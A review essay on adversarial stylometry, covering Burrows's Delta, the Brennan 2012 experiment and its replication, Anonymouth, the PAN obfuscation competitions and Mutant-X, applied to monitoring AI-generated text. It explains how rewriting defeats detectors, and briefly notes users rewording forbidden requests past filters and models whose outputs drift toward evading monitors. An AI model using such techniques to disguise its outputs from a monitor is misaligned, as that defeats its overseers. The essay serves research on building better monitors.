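# Lessons of Authorship Obfuscation and Adversarial Stylometry for Monitoring AI Text

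## Recognising writers by style, and the tasks of text monitoring

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to establish who wrote a text. It rests on the assumption that people have language habits that are steady enough to recognise and mostly too small to notice, such as preferring "whilst" to "while" or using semicolons at a certain rate. Scholars have applied it to Shakespeare's plays and to letters from the American Civil War, and courts in Britain and the United States have heard it as evidence.

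Most work on recognising writers by style assumed that the writer was not trying to hide. Adversarial stylometry studies what happens when writers try to defeat the analysis, either on their own or with software. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) presented this as a new area of research and tested whether untrained people could disguise their own writing. It was concerned with privacy, especially for whistleblowers and activists. Similar questions now come up about text that language models write and text that people send to them. A teacher may want to know whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay, and an AI company may want to know whether one person is behind two accounts. In both cases, somebody may have altered the text to make the test fail.

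### What stylometry measures

The standard test case is the *Federalist*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under the shared name Publius. Hamilton and Madison both claimed the same twelve. Sentence length does not help to tell the two men apart, since Hamilton's undisputed essays average 34.55 words per sentence and Madison's 34.59. Small words work much better. *An Accessible Python based Author Identification Process*, which reworks the case with modern tools, reports that Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used counts of this kind to attribute all twelve essays to Madison, though Laramée (2018), in a tutorial on the case, mentions later research suggesting that the two men co-wrote more of the *Federalist*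 than anyone had suspected.

"Upon" is a function word, one of the articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words that hold a sentence together but carry little information about its subject. Writers need these words whatever the topic and choose them largely without thinking, so a writer's use of them stays steady and, as Laramée notes, is very hard for a forger to copy.

Later feature sets add many other measurements but still rely on function words. Writeprints-Static, which Brennan and colleagues assembled as a version of the earlier Writeprints system that needs less computation, turns any text into 557 numbers. Of these, 403 are frequencies of function words, 22 are frequencies of parts of speech (how often the writer uses nouns, say, or adverbs), and eight concern punctuation. Another 116 count characters. They cover 26 letters, ten digits, 21 special characters, 39 common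 pairs of adjacent characters and 20 common runs of three, which catch endings and spellings that a word list misses. The remaining eight are totals and ratios, including average word length and the shares of words that occur only once or twice. Sentence length is not in the set, but it is one of nine measurements in a simpler set that the same team tried. The simpler set's accuracy in identifying the right author fell from 63% to 25% as the number of candidates grew.

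Some of the 557 features reflect a text's subject more than what a reader would call style. A report on company accounts, for example, contains many digits whoever wrote it. A program that learns from such features can come to recognise a writer's usual subject, and then fail when the writer changes it.

An attributor, the program that identifies the writer, must learn from labelled examples which combinations of measurements go with which writer. Brennan and colleagues used a support vector machine, which looks for boundaries between different writers' texts in the space of all 557 measurements. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, gave the same features to a random forest, a set of 50 decision trees that vote. With 15 bloggers and 80 training posts from each, the forest picked the right blogger for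 76.7% of new posts, compared with 6.7% for random guessing.

The newest language models can identify a writer without being given a list of features to measure. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without providing candidates, writing samples or web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. Success depended on the writer having published a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, identified none of 91 stories by authors it rated as unknown to it. The models give reasons and quote the text, but nobody can list what they measure in the way one can for Writeprints-Static. A much simpler method is more useful for seeing how an attribution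 works and how a disguise might break it.

### Burrows's Delta, worked by hand

John Burrows proposed his Delta measure in 2002. It needs only word counts and arithmetic, and scholars still rely on it. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) applies two standard methods, Delta and support vector machines. In *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) built new variants of Delta and tested them on literature in four languages.

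Raw word rates need a correction first, because "the" is so common that a slight shift in it would swamp a large one in "whilst". Burrows therefore converted each rate to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average for a group of authors:

z = (rate − mean rate across the authors) ÷ standard deviation across the authors

Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of the disputed text and those of a candidate. For n words:

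Δ = (|z₁(text) − z₁(candidate)| + … + |zₙ(text) − zₙ(candidate)|) ÷ n

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the likeliest author.

This example uses three function words and two candidates, Hamilton and Madison. Jay never claimed the disputed essays, but his writing counts towards the average. With only two authors, every candidate's z-score would be plus or minus 0.71. The rates below, in uses per thousand words, come from *An Accessible Python based Author Identification Process*, and the means and standard deviations are calculated from them.

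| Word | Hamilton | Madison | Jay | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upon | 3.012 | 0.161 | 0.107 | 1.093 | 1.662 | 0.112 |
| on | 3.037 | 6.817 | 4.721 | 4.858 | 1.894 | 7.077 |
| whilst | 0.008 | 0.277 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.337 |

For "upon", Hamilton's z-score is (3.012 − 1.093) ÷ 1.662 = 1.15, Madison's is −0.56 and that of the disputed essays is −0.59. In the same order, the scores are −0.96, 1.03 and 1.17 for "on", and −0.55, 1.15 and 1.53 for "whilst". The disputed essays differ from Hamilton by 1.74, 2.13 and 2.08, which gives a Delta of about 2.0. They differ from Madison by only 0.03, 0.14 and 0.38, which gives a Delta of about 0.2 and makes him by far the closer match.

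His lead is exaggerated because the three words in the table were chosen to tell the two men apart. Burrows's procedure instead uses the most frequent words, whatever they are. Laramée ran it with the 30 most frequent words on *Federalist* 64, an essay that survives in draft among Jay's papers. Jay came first with a Delta of 1.535, and the disputed essays, treated as a separate candidate, came second with 1.537.

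Suppose the writer of the disputed essays had disguised his style by changing 2.9 uses of "on" per thousand words to "upon" and every "whilst" to "while", a little over three swaps per thousand words. By the same arithmetic, Delta would then be about 0.2 for Hamilton and 1.6 for Madison, and the method would wrongly name Hamilton. In 2006 work cited by Brennan and colleagues, Gary Kacmarcik and Michael Gamon produced the same switch with 14 changes per thousand words, although they altered the word counts rather than the essays themselves.

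### Attribution, verification and their errors

Delta always selects one of the candidates, even when the real author is not on the list. This does no harm in closed-set attribution, where the list is known to be complete. Brennan and colleagues give the example of Alice, who posts an anonymous letter about abuses at her company, and her employer Bob, who has about a hundred staff and plenty of writing from each. If the letter came from inside the company, Bob's list of staff includes its author. Open-set attribution has to allow for an author who is not on the list, and the test that Desai and colleagues ran is an extreme form of it.

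*On divergence-based author obfuscation*, by Bevendorff, Wenzel and colleagues, defines authorship verification as the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. A school that suspects a student of hiring a ghostwriter has one named student and one essay, and wants a yes-or-no answer. *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019) adapts Delta to this task by adding other authors as decoys and attributing the essay to the student only if the student's own writing is the nearest to it. Someone has to choose the number of decoys, and using more of them catches more ghostwriters but also wrongly flags more honest students.

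For closed-set attribution, accuracy, the share of texts attributed to the right author, is usually enough. Detection needs measures that separate missed cases from false accusations, because the two errors hurt different people. Suppose a language model wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 90 essays, 80 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged essays that are model-written, is 80 out of 90, or 89%. Its recall, the share of model-written essays that it flags, is 80%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.84. The false positive rate, the share of human-written essays that it flags, is 10 out of 900, or 1.1%. Precision also depends on how common model-written essays are among those checked, so a low false positive rate does not guarantee that most accusations are right.

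Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs one picks the threshold above which a text is flagged. A stricter threshold means fewer false accusations but more misses, so a recall figure means very little without the false positive rate. Desai and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated documents and flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents, a false positive rate of 0.01%. The rate rose to 0.5% on recent news articles, though some of those may not have been written by humans. Identifying individual writers involves the same trade-off. When Fable 5.2 reported confidence of 25% or more, it named the right person 87% of the time.

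### What a disguise must do, and what each side knows

A writer who wants to avoid being identified can obfuscate, changing their style so that an attributor no longer identifies them as the author, or imitate, writing so that the attributor identifies a particular other person instead. Brennan and colleagues note that imitation amounts to framing that person.

In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) set three aims for an obfuscator, which is software that rewrites a text to hide its author. The new text must evade the attributor, keep its meaning, and go unnoticed as a disguise, a property they call stealth. PAN, a series of shared competitions in text forensics, uses the words safe, sound and sensible for much the same requirements. It measures safety with automatic verification programs, so "safe" always means safe against those programs, and human reviewers judge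 the other two.

Each of these aims is easy to meet alone. A blank page is safe because it reveals nothing about the author's style, and an unaltered text is sound because it keeps its meaning. PAN's instructions to competitors include a sample rewrite of the sentence about the quick brown fox: "Lazy lay the dog when an auburn fox quickly jumped over him." The rewrite roughly keeps the meaning and changes the word counts, but it doesn't read like ordinary prose. How much that matters depends on who is hiding. Alice can tolerate Bob noticing that the letter is disguised, because he still has a hundred suspects, but a student is in trouble as soon as an essay shows signs of a tool for evading AI detectors.

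Success also depends on what each side knows about the other. A writer who wants to steer a disguise away from one style or towards another needs a practice attributor to test it on. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, distinguish four kinds of access the writer might have. With query access, the writer practises on the same attributor that the text will face. With architecture access, the writer has the same kind of model but different training data, and with data access, the same data but a different kind of model. Gröndahl and Asokan consider surrogate access, where the writer has neither, the most realistic case.

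On the attributor's side, a weak adversary in their scheme has no access to the writer's technique and trusts the attributor's answer. A strong adversary has the same obfuscator, can run it on other texts, and can train on the results. Zhai and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which the person running the attributor knows that a tool has altered the text but not which one. Almost any disguise will look good in an experiment that gives the writer query access while the attributor's side suspects nothing, so published success rates should be read with that in mind.

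### The monitoring tasks

The privacy literature treats the hidden writer as the person to protect and the attributor as the attacker. People who monitor text use the same mathematics but usually side with the attributor. They also extend the meaning of "author", in a different way for each of four tasks.

Judging whether a text is AI-generated resembles attribution with two candidates, except that each candidate is a group: all language models or all human writers. People with a reason to hide AI use include students, sellers of fake reviews and freelancers whose clients are paying for human work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three commercial AI-text detectors, describes Pangram as a trained neural classifier, Originality.ai as a classifier trained on a large labelled collection of human and AI writing, and GPTZero as relying on how surprising the word choices are and how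 much that surprise varies through the text. Detectors may also differ in what they count as AI text. Desai and colleagues count a human text as AI prose once a model has polished it, including a set of documents in which the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its label only above a certain amount of editing. Two detectors can therefore disagree about an essay without either being wrong by its own definition.

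Model attribution goes a step further and names the language model, or the laboratory, that produced a text. La Cava, Macko and colleagues, in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, present it as a harder problem that follows from asking whether a text is human or AI. Because the author is a product, the people who might want to hide it are its operators, for instance a propaganda network that doesn't want its supplier to cut it off, or a company that trained its own model on a competitor's outputs. Such training, called distillation, can pass style from one model to another, so a text may not have a single author. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the best models usually misattributed text from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. New models also keep appearing, so no list of candidates stays complete for long.

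When a provider examines what users send to a model, the author is whoever is behind the account: a person, a team or another program. The provider may have little use for a legal name, and more often wants to verify whether the same author is behind several accounts. A banned user has a reason to hide, and so does an organisation that spreads its requests over many accounts so that none stands out. Other users disguise the request rather than themselves, rewording something forbidden until a filter no longer catches it. The three aims still apply to them, since the wording has to get past the filter, look ordinary and still convey to the model what they want. A typical chat message is also far shorter than the roughly 6,500 words that Brennan and colleagues had from each writer. Most users who would rather stay anonymous have done nothing wrong.

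Examining what a model writes differs from the other tasks because the provider already knows which model produced the text. It does not know what shaped the output, which could be the model's usual behaviour, a user's instructions, or a passage that a third party planted in a document the model was processing. A user may want harmful material in a harmless-looking form. The model itself may also disguise what it writes if training has rewarded text that gets past a monitor, whether or not it intends to hide anything. The nearest task in stylometry is obfuscation detection, which means deciding whether a text is disguised, whoever wrote it. The provider has an advantage over Bob because it can have the same model write as many comparison texts as it needs, on any subject, while Bob has only what his staff happen to have written.

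## What happens when people disguise their own writing

Much of the evidence on manual disguise goes back to an experiment in which Brennan and colleagues asked ordinary people to hide their writing style. Nearly all seemed to succeed with little effort. A later team repeated the experiment and also found that disguise works, but the effect was much smaller when they compared the disguised texts with suitable undisguised ones.

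### The 2012 experiment

Brennan and colleagues recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They received 100 submissions and kept the 45 that followed the instructions. Each writer supplied at least 6,500 words of formal prose they had already written, such as school essays and work reports, which the team cut into passages of about 500 words. Each writer then wrote two new passages. The job took about an hour.

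For the first new passage, the writers described their neighbourhood in 500 words, as if for a college application, while trying to hide who they were without any advice on how to do it. For the second, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and narrated their own day in the third person, imitating his style. The obfuscation task always came first because the team feared that people who had just imitated McCarthy would imitate him again in that task.

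The team then used three methods to identify the writers. The first was the support vector machine with the 557 Writeprints-Static features, and the second was a neural network that used nine simple measurements. The third compared only vocabulary, ignoring the 319 most common English words. For every other word that the disputed passage shared with a candidate's writing, it multiplied the number of shared uses by the word's number of synonyms, and it picked the candidate with the highest total. The idea is that choosing a word with several synonyms, such as "verdant", reveals more about a writer than using a word with none. Accuracy depends heavily on which people are on the candidate list, so the team drew 1,000 random lists at each of eight sizes, from five to 40 candidates, and averaged the results.

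Attribution accuracy on the writers' earlier prose was above 95% at best. On the obfuscated passages it fell to about the level of guessing, and only the support vector machine did better. The imitations also hid their writers, and up to 67% of them were attributed to McCarthy, depending on the method. The support vector machine named McCarthy about half as often as the other two methods did. Brennan and Greenstadt's *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* had reported imitation success rates of 68% to 91% after 30 to 40 minutes of work, in a smaller 2009 version of the experiment with 15 writers and at most five candidates in the main tests.

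Results varied between people, which the averages don't show. Some participants disguised their writing badly, and the attributors often assigned other people's obfuscated passages to the same few candidates. An employer like Bob who trusts the program's answer could therefore accuse an employee whose ordinary writing resembles disguised writing.

### What the writers changed

Many participants said afterwards that they had "dumbed down" their writing, with shorter sentences and fewer descriptive words. Measurements showed that both new passages had shorter sentences and shorter, simpler words than the participants' earlier prose. The imitations also contained more verbs and more personal pronouns, though the increase in pronouns probably came from the instruction to write in the third person.

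The neural network was especially vulnerable to these changes. Its nine measurements include average sentence length, syllables per word and two readability scores, all of which shift when somebody simplifies their prose. In Writeprints-Static, word length is one of hundreds of features, most of which count function words, and few people think about those when they try to sound different. Brennan and colleagues suggest that this is why the attributor with the widest feature set held up best against imitation. Their explanation fits another of their results. When they gave a support vector machine the same nine measurements as the neural network, the two scored 65.1% and 65.9% on undisguised text, so the choice of algorithm seems to have mattered much less than the choice of features.

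The vocabulary method did very well on ordinary prose but mistook the imitations for McCarthy's writing as often as the neural network did. Participants said they had chosen grim, descriptive words when imitating McCarthy. The method measured only word choice, so they had probably changed the one feature it relied on.

### The missing control group

The experiment's high and low accuracy figures come from different kinds of text. For the high figure, the team trained each attributor on nine tenths of the earlier passages, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every passage had been tested. A typical participant had submitted five documents, which would yield 13 or more passages. An attributor tested on part of an essay about marketing, for example, had therefore probably trained on other parts of the same essay, and could do well by recognising the subject.

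The obfuscated passages were all about neighbourhoods, but probably few of the earlier essays and reports were. The attributors faced a new topic, a new genre and a disguise all at once, so the experiment could not show how much each contributed to the fall in accuracy. It needed a control group of people who described their neighbourhood without trying to disguise their writing.

The imitation result is also hard to interpret because McCarthy's writing was the only fiction among the candidates, while the participants' earlier writing was scholarly or professional. Narrating a day in the third person makes a participant's writing more like *The Road* even if it copies none of McCarthy's habits, and an attributor that must choose from a closed list picks the closest match. The team did not measure how often an ordinary third-person account of a day would be attributed to McCarthy, so the share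 of the 67% that reflects skill at imitation is unknown.

### The replication

In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) first reran the analysis on the original texts. With 40 candidates, their rebuilt support vector machine correctly identified the author of 82.1% of undisguised passages, almost exactly the original figure, and its accuracy again dropped sharply on disguised passages. The original calculations were therefore sound, but the experiment's design still had to be examined.

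For the new experiment, they collected writing from 65 people in the spring of 2019, also through Mechanical Turk. Everyone wrote about their neighbourhood and was randomly assigned to one of three groups: 27 people had to obfuscate their style, 17 had to imitate McCarthy, and 21 received no instruction about style. The table gives the support vector machine's accuracy for each group. The imitation group was too small for lists of 20.

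| Candidates | Guessing | No disguise | Obfuscation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 48.9% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 36.6% | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 32.3% | 7.4% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 30.2% | 4.3% | – |

The original study lacked the "no disguise" column. With ten candidates, the attributor correctly identified only 37% of people who were not hiding their style, because they were writing about something new. Measured in the original way, obfuscation would seem to lower accuracy by about 70 points, from more than 80% on familiar material to near the 10% expected from guessing. Measured against the control group, it lowered accuracy by 23 points, roughly a third as much. The comparison is loose, since it involves two sets of writers and the original support vector machine stayed a little above guessing.

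Disguise is still a useful defence. A change of topic had already removed much of the attributor's advantage, and obfuscation removed most of the rest. With ten candidates, the attributor beat guessing by 27 points on undisguised essays and by four points on obfuscated ones. Someone in Alice's position, disguising an open letter that is unlike anything in her work email, benefits from both the change of topic and the obfuscation.

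The replication also complicates the explanation based on wide feature sets. Wang and colleagues ran a second attributor that used only the counts of 512 function words, and disguise reduced its accuracy in much the same way. People who try to simplify their prose evidently change their function words too, whether or not they mean to.

The evidence is weaker for imitation than for obfuscation. Wang and colleagues report that every difference from the control group is statistically significant, but their tests compare 1,000 random candidate lists that reuse the same few essays. A group of 21 people, for example, allows only 21 different lists of 20. With 20 candidates, the results amount to about six of 21 writers recognised without disguise and about one of 27 with obfuscation, which is a convincing difference. With 15 candidates, they amount to about three of 17 writers recognised with imitation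 and seven of 21 without disguise, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the original study, imitation hid writers from the support vector machine better than obfuscation did, but in the replication obfuscation worked better. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants differ in skill, or that McCarthy is easier to imitate in a narrative of a day than in a description of a street. They did not measure how often the imitations passed as McCarthy's, so there is still no control to compare with the 67%. They also ran the control group's essays through round-trip machine translation, which lowered accuracy about as much as imitation did.

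### Anonymouth and the limits of advice

The Drexel University group behind the 2012 experiment built Anonymouth, a program meant to help people disguise their writing better than they can by instinct, by showing them which habits give them away. According to *Anonymouth Revamped* (2013), the user supplies the document to disguise, samples of their own earlier writing, and documents by at least three other people. An attributor trained on the samples measures how recognisable the document is. The program then looks for clusters in the feature values of all the texts, proposes several sets of target values, and tests each set on the attributor. It keeps the set that hides the user best and suggests edits that would move the document towards it. The user edits the document and repeats the analysis until satisfied.

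The suggestions were hard to use. The first version displayed features such as short runs of characters and asked the user to make them more or less frequent. The title of the paper that introduced the tool, *Use Fewer Instances of the Letter "i"*, illustrates this kind of advice. According to *Anonymouth Revamped*, such suggestions made the program "completely unusable", and people surveyed in the original user study also found its interface unintuitive and not informative enough. The revised version offered other ways of phrasing an idea and pointed out elements to add or remove. An article in The New Republic describes it flagging recurring words, repeated punctuation and the rhythm of sentences.

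Redesigning the interface could solve only part of the problem. A writer can decide to use shorter sentences, but can hardly use a particular three-letter sequence 20% less often and still say what they mean. Much of a wide feature set consists of the features that are hardest to change on purpose, so people are worst at following a tool's advice about them.

A user who followed every suggestion would still know only that the document had evaded Anonymouth's own attributor when tested against comparison authors the user had chosen. Brennan and colleagues had already listed this as an open problem, since changes tailored to one recognition method may not work against another. The problem now matters little in practice for Anonymouth, which nobody maintains. Wang and colleagues call the tool virtually unusable on current operating systems and know of no maintained replacement that a non-technical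 writer could use.

### Imitation by people and by language models

Imitating a particular person is harder than avoiding one's own habits, because the writer has to notice the other person's habits and reproduce them accurately. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie on a trip around the world and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose.

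Language models might imitate a person's style better than people do, since they can read far more of that person's writing than a human imitator would have patience for. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used emails from 76 employees of the energy company Enron, text and chat messages from 46 people, and tweets from 60. In each collection, they picked one person's text at random and had the model rewrite it in the style of each of the others, with samples of the target's writing in the prompt.

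The simplest prompt was a one-sentence instruction. The most elaborate had the model propose three plans, vote on them, write five drafts and vote again. Two other prompts fell in between. The model wrote one of them for itself, and the other told it to act as an expert mimic and gave it a checklist of features to copy, including punctuation, rare words and misspellings.

Six verification methods were applied to the results. Three used statistics such as shared character sequences or patterns of function words, and three were neural networks. Each gave a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the target had written the text with how probable it would be if somebody else had. A positive score is evidence that the target wrote the text, a negative score is evidence that somebody else did, and a score near zero is inconclusive.

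The large majority of scores were negative in all three collections and for all four kinds of prompt. The elaborate prompt did no better than the single-sentence one. The methods rejected the fake tweets most firmly and the fake emails least firmly, and one neural network, AdHominem, often gave scores close to zero.

Zeng and Nini also checked, as a form of control, how often each method rejected genuine texts by the wrong person. Two of the statistical methods rejected GPT-4o's impersonations slightly less often than these genuine texts, so the imitation occasionally worked on them. Two of the neural networks, LUAR and STAR, rejected the impersonations more often. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for impersonations than for real emails by the target's colleagues. Since a rate cannot exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of those real emails.

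The likely reason is that the impersonations kept traits of the model's own style. They had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the targets' writing, whereas people reuse favourite words and phrases. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and STAR may have worked partly as AI-text detectors, rejecting the impersonations because a machine wrote them. If so, the same methods might do less well against a skilled human imitator, or against a model that repeats itself as people do.

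These results do not show that people imitate better than language models. McCarthy's style is unusually distinctive, and an attributor choosing from a closed list only had to place a passage closer to McCarthy than to a few dozen essayists. Many passages that passed as McCarthy's might have failed a verification test. Zeng and Nini also chose to study a beginner's attack. They did not train a model on the target's writing or use a verifier's feedback to improve its imitations, and they tested no model newer than GPT-4o. They also did not test the imitations on human readers, who may be easier to deceive than the programs.

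The study also does not report how the verification methods scored each collection's single source text before the model rewrote it. If the original scored as very unlike the target and the rewrite as only somewhat unlike it, the model had learned part of the style, even though both scores were negative.

Language models are much better at the easier task of hiding the original writer. Wang (2025), in *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models*, found that small models told only to "write differently" lowered attribution accuracy to near chance, and that adding examples of a style to copy often made the disguise worse.

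### Matching the control to the disguise

People testing text monitors can repeat the mistake of the 2012 experiment. Suppose an AI-text detector catches 95% of AI-written student essays, 60% of AI-written product reviews, and 50% of such reviews after they have been run through a paraphrasing tool. A tester who compares only the first and last figures could attribute the whole 45-point drop to the tool, when the tool accounts for 10 points and the change from essays to reviews accounts for the other 35. Training the detector on more paraphrased essays would then address only the smaller part of the drop.

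A test of evasion therefore needs undisguised control texts that match the disguised ones in topic and genre, and preferably in length. With human writers, this means assigning the disguise at random, as Wang and colleagues did. They later realised they could have saved money by asking each person for several essays and randomising both the topic and the type of disguise. Controls are easier to get when software disguises an existing text, because the tester can score the same text before and after. When a model generates disguised text from the start, the tester can give it the same request with and without the instruction to evade.

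The same comparison helps avoid giving a monitor too much credit. If a provider's system for linking accounts rejects a language model's imitation of a customer, it may have detected that the style was not the customer's, or only that a machine wrote the message. Having the model write a message on the same subject without imitating the customer would help show which. If the system rejects both messages equally firmly, its success is little evidence of how well it would detect a human impostor.

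## How software rewrites a text to hide its author

Software can count and change the small features that people overlook when they disguise their own writing, but any change of style can alter the meaning or make the text read oddly. Obfuscators differ mainly in what they change and how they check that they have changed enough. The simplest apply a fixed procedure once. Others keep editing until a measurement suggests that the author is hidden, and the newest use a language model to rewrite the text.

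### How many changes it takes

Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006), in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, made an early estimate with the *Federalist*. They treated Madison as an author trying to hide that he wrote the 12 disputed essays. From 65 essays of known authorship, they built a decision tree, a classifier that tests whether a word's rate is above or below a threshold. They noted the first word it tested, removed that word and built a new tree. Repeating this gave them a ranked list of telltale words with a target rate for each. Adjusting the words at the top of the list still left half of the essays attributed to Madison, because many of the words were rare. They therefore kept only the 35 words that each made up more than 0.1% of Madison's or Hamilton's writing, and adjusted the first 14.

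Essay 49 needed 42 changes in 3,849 words, including nine fewer uses of "on", six more of "upon" and seven more of "to". The average was 14.2 changes per thousand words. After the changes, all five attribution methods tested assigned all 12 essays to Hamilton.

However, Kacmarcik and Gamon edited word counts rather than sentences, so they could treat each word separately. Anyone adding six uses of "upon" to the text of essay 49 would have to find places for them, and the new phrasing would change the rates of other words. The figure of 14 changes is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast of the work involved.

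Changing the 14 words also worked only against simple attributors. A method called unmasking trains a classifier to tell two sets of texts apart, removes the words that helped most, and repeats the process. If one person wrote both sets, accuracy falls quickly, because only a few surface habits separated them. Unmasking still identified Madison as the author after the 14 words had changed. Adjusting all 35, at 25.1 changes per thousand words, made him harder to recognise.

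### Procedures that run once

Round-trip translation needs only the text. A machine-translation system translates it into one or more other languages and back into English, in the hope that the system's wording will replace the writer's. One entry to the 2016 PAN competition translated the text from English to German to French and back to English. The process doesn't measure style, so it ends with the last translation whether or not the author is hidden. Short, simple sentences and misspellings can come back unchanged. Early translation systems also produced poor English, which made the method look like a weak baseline for years.

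Another 2016 entry, by Georgi Karadzhov and colleagues, measured features of a text, such as words per sentence and the ratio of punctuation marks to words, and used rules to edit the text toward the average for a large collection. It could split or merge sentences, add or remove common words, swap in synonyms from a dictionary, and correct or introduce spelling mistakes. The method can stop editing when the features it measures reach the average, but it has no such target for other features. Its developers found that splitting sentences and deleting words helped to hide the author but made the text much harder to read.

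A 2017 entry simplified the text instead. It expanded contractions, so that "don't" became "do not", replaced words with synonyms, and deleted linking phrases, explanations attached to names, and most material in brackets. The program stopped once it had applied all its rules, without checking whether anyone could still recognise the author. It also deleted some information that the writer may have wanted to keep.

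### The PAN competitions

PAN ran its author obfuscation task from 2016 to 2018. For each problem, entrants received a text and other writing by the same author, and had to rewrite the text so that verification programs no longer matched it to that author. The 2018 test set contained 464 problems. *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018* (Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues, 2018) tested seven obfuscators against 44 author identification programs, which made it hard for an obfuscator to do well by exploiting the weakness of one program. Human reviewers scored the rewritten texts for meaning and readability.

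No entry did well on everything. Bevendorff, Potthast and colleagues (2019), a team that includes three of the organisers, divide the entries into two groups in *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation*. Some applied cautious rules that changed too little to defeat most good verifiers, while others fooled several verifiers but produced rather unreadable text.

The three entries described above were the best in PAN's 2018 ranking. In *A Girl Has No Name*, Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019) retested them against two attributors, a random forest with the Writeprints-Static features and a neural network that takes the words themselves as input. The table shows how many percentage points each attributor's accuracy fell for five of the essay writers from the 2012 experiment and for ten bloggers. On the undisguised texts, accuracy was between 73% and 87%.

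| Obfuscator | Random forest, essays | Neural network, essays | Random forest, blogs | Neural network, blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 10.0 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 25.5 |
| Averaging rules | 7.0 | 6.6 | 23.7 | 33.5 |
| Simplification | 30.3 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 13.5 |

Simplification lowered the random forest's score on the essays by 30 points but did not affect the neural network's. Deleting brackets and contractions changes many of the counts in Writeprints-Static but leaves most of the vocabulary unchanged, and the neural network probably relied on vocabulary.

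### Search guided by an attributor

Mahmood and colleagues ran these tests to provide a comparison for their own obfuscator, Mutant-X, which consults an attributor as it works. It needs the text and an attributor that already knows the author's style. Starting with the original as its only version, it repeats four steps:

1. It makes five copies of every version it holds and replaces 5% of the words in each copy.
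2. It picks some versions at random, cuts pairs of them at a random point and swaps the halves.
3. It scores every version and keeps the best five.
4. It stops if the attributor no longer names the real author for one of them, or after 25 rounds.

The replacements come from a word embedding, a kind of map in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. Mutant-X picks a random word other than a proper name and swaps it for one of up to five close neighbours. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so the team adjusted the map to keep words of opposite sentiment apart.

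The score in step 3 balances evasion against meaning:

score = 1 ÷ (0.75 × confidence + 0.25 × (1 − METEOR))

Confidence is the probability that the attributor assigns to the real author. METEOR is a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1. It rises with the number of words two texts share, counting synonyms and different forms of a word, and falls if their order differs. With these weights, lowering confidence by 0.1 offsets a 0.3 drop in METEOR, so a version with confidence 0.3 and METEOR 0.6 scores the same as one with confidence 0.4 and METEOR 0.9. Mutant-X runs the whole search 100 times and returns the successful version with the highest METEOR.

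Mutant-X cut a random forest's accuracy on the five essay writers from 87% to 23% when the same classifier guided its search. When the neural network was used for both guidance and testing, accuracy fell by 20 points. Mutant-X beat all three PAN entries in every test, and its METEOR scores were also higher, at about 0.5 compared with 0.3 to 0.5. But the comparison favoured Mutant-X because its search optimised directly for both measures, while the PAN entries had access to neither.

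The advantage disappeared when Mahmood and colleagues guided the search with the random forest and tested the results on other attributors. A support vector machine with the same 557 features identified 90% of the texts both before and after the disguise. The neural network's accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. All the percentages in this test are multiples of a thirtieth, which suggests about 30 test texts, so the rise amounts to a single text. The lack of any fall is still striking. Mutant-X stops as soon as the guiding attributor's output changes to a different author. At that point the text may be only just past that attributor's decision boundary, and other attributors have different boundaries. To remedy this, the team proposed continuing the search beyond that point and using several attributors as guides.

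Some word swaps are harmless, such as "infants" for "babies", but others turned "fact" into "hunch", "a group" into "a organization" and a reputation management toolbox into a reputation management wrench. In a 2020 follow-up, Mahmood and colleagues criticised earlier work on obfuscation, including Mutant-X, for ignoring readers who look for such traces.

### Search guided by statistical distance

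Bevendorff and colleagues avoid dependence on any one attributor by measuring style directly. Their obfuscator takes the text and other writing by the same author, and counts how often each run of three characters, or trigram, occurs in both. If P and Q are the two lists of relative frequencies and M is their average, the distance between them is:

JSD = ½ × Σ P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)

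distance = √(2 × JSD)

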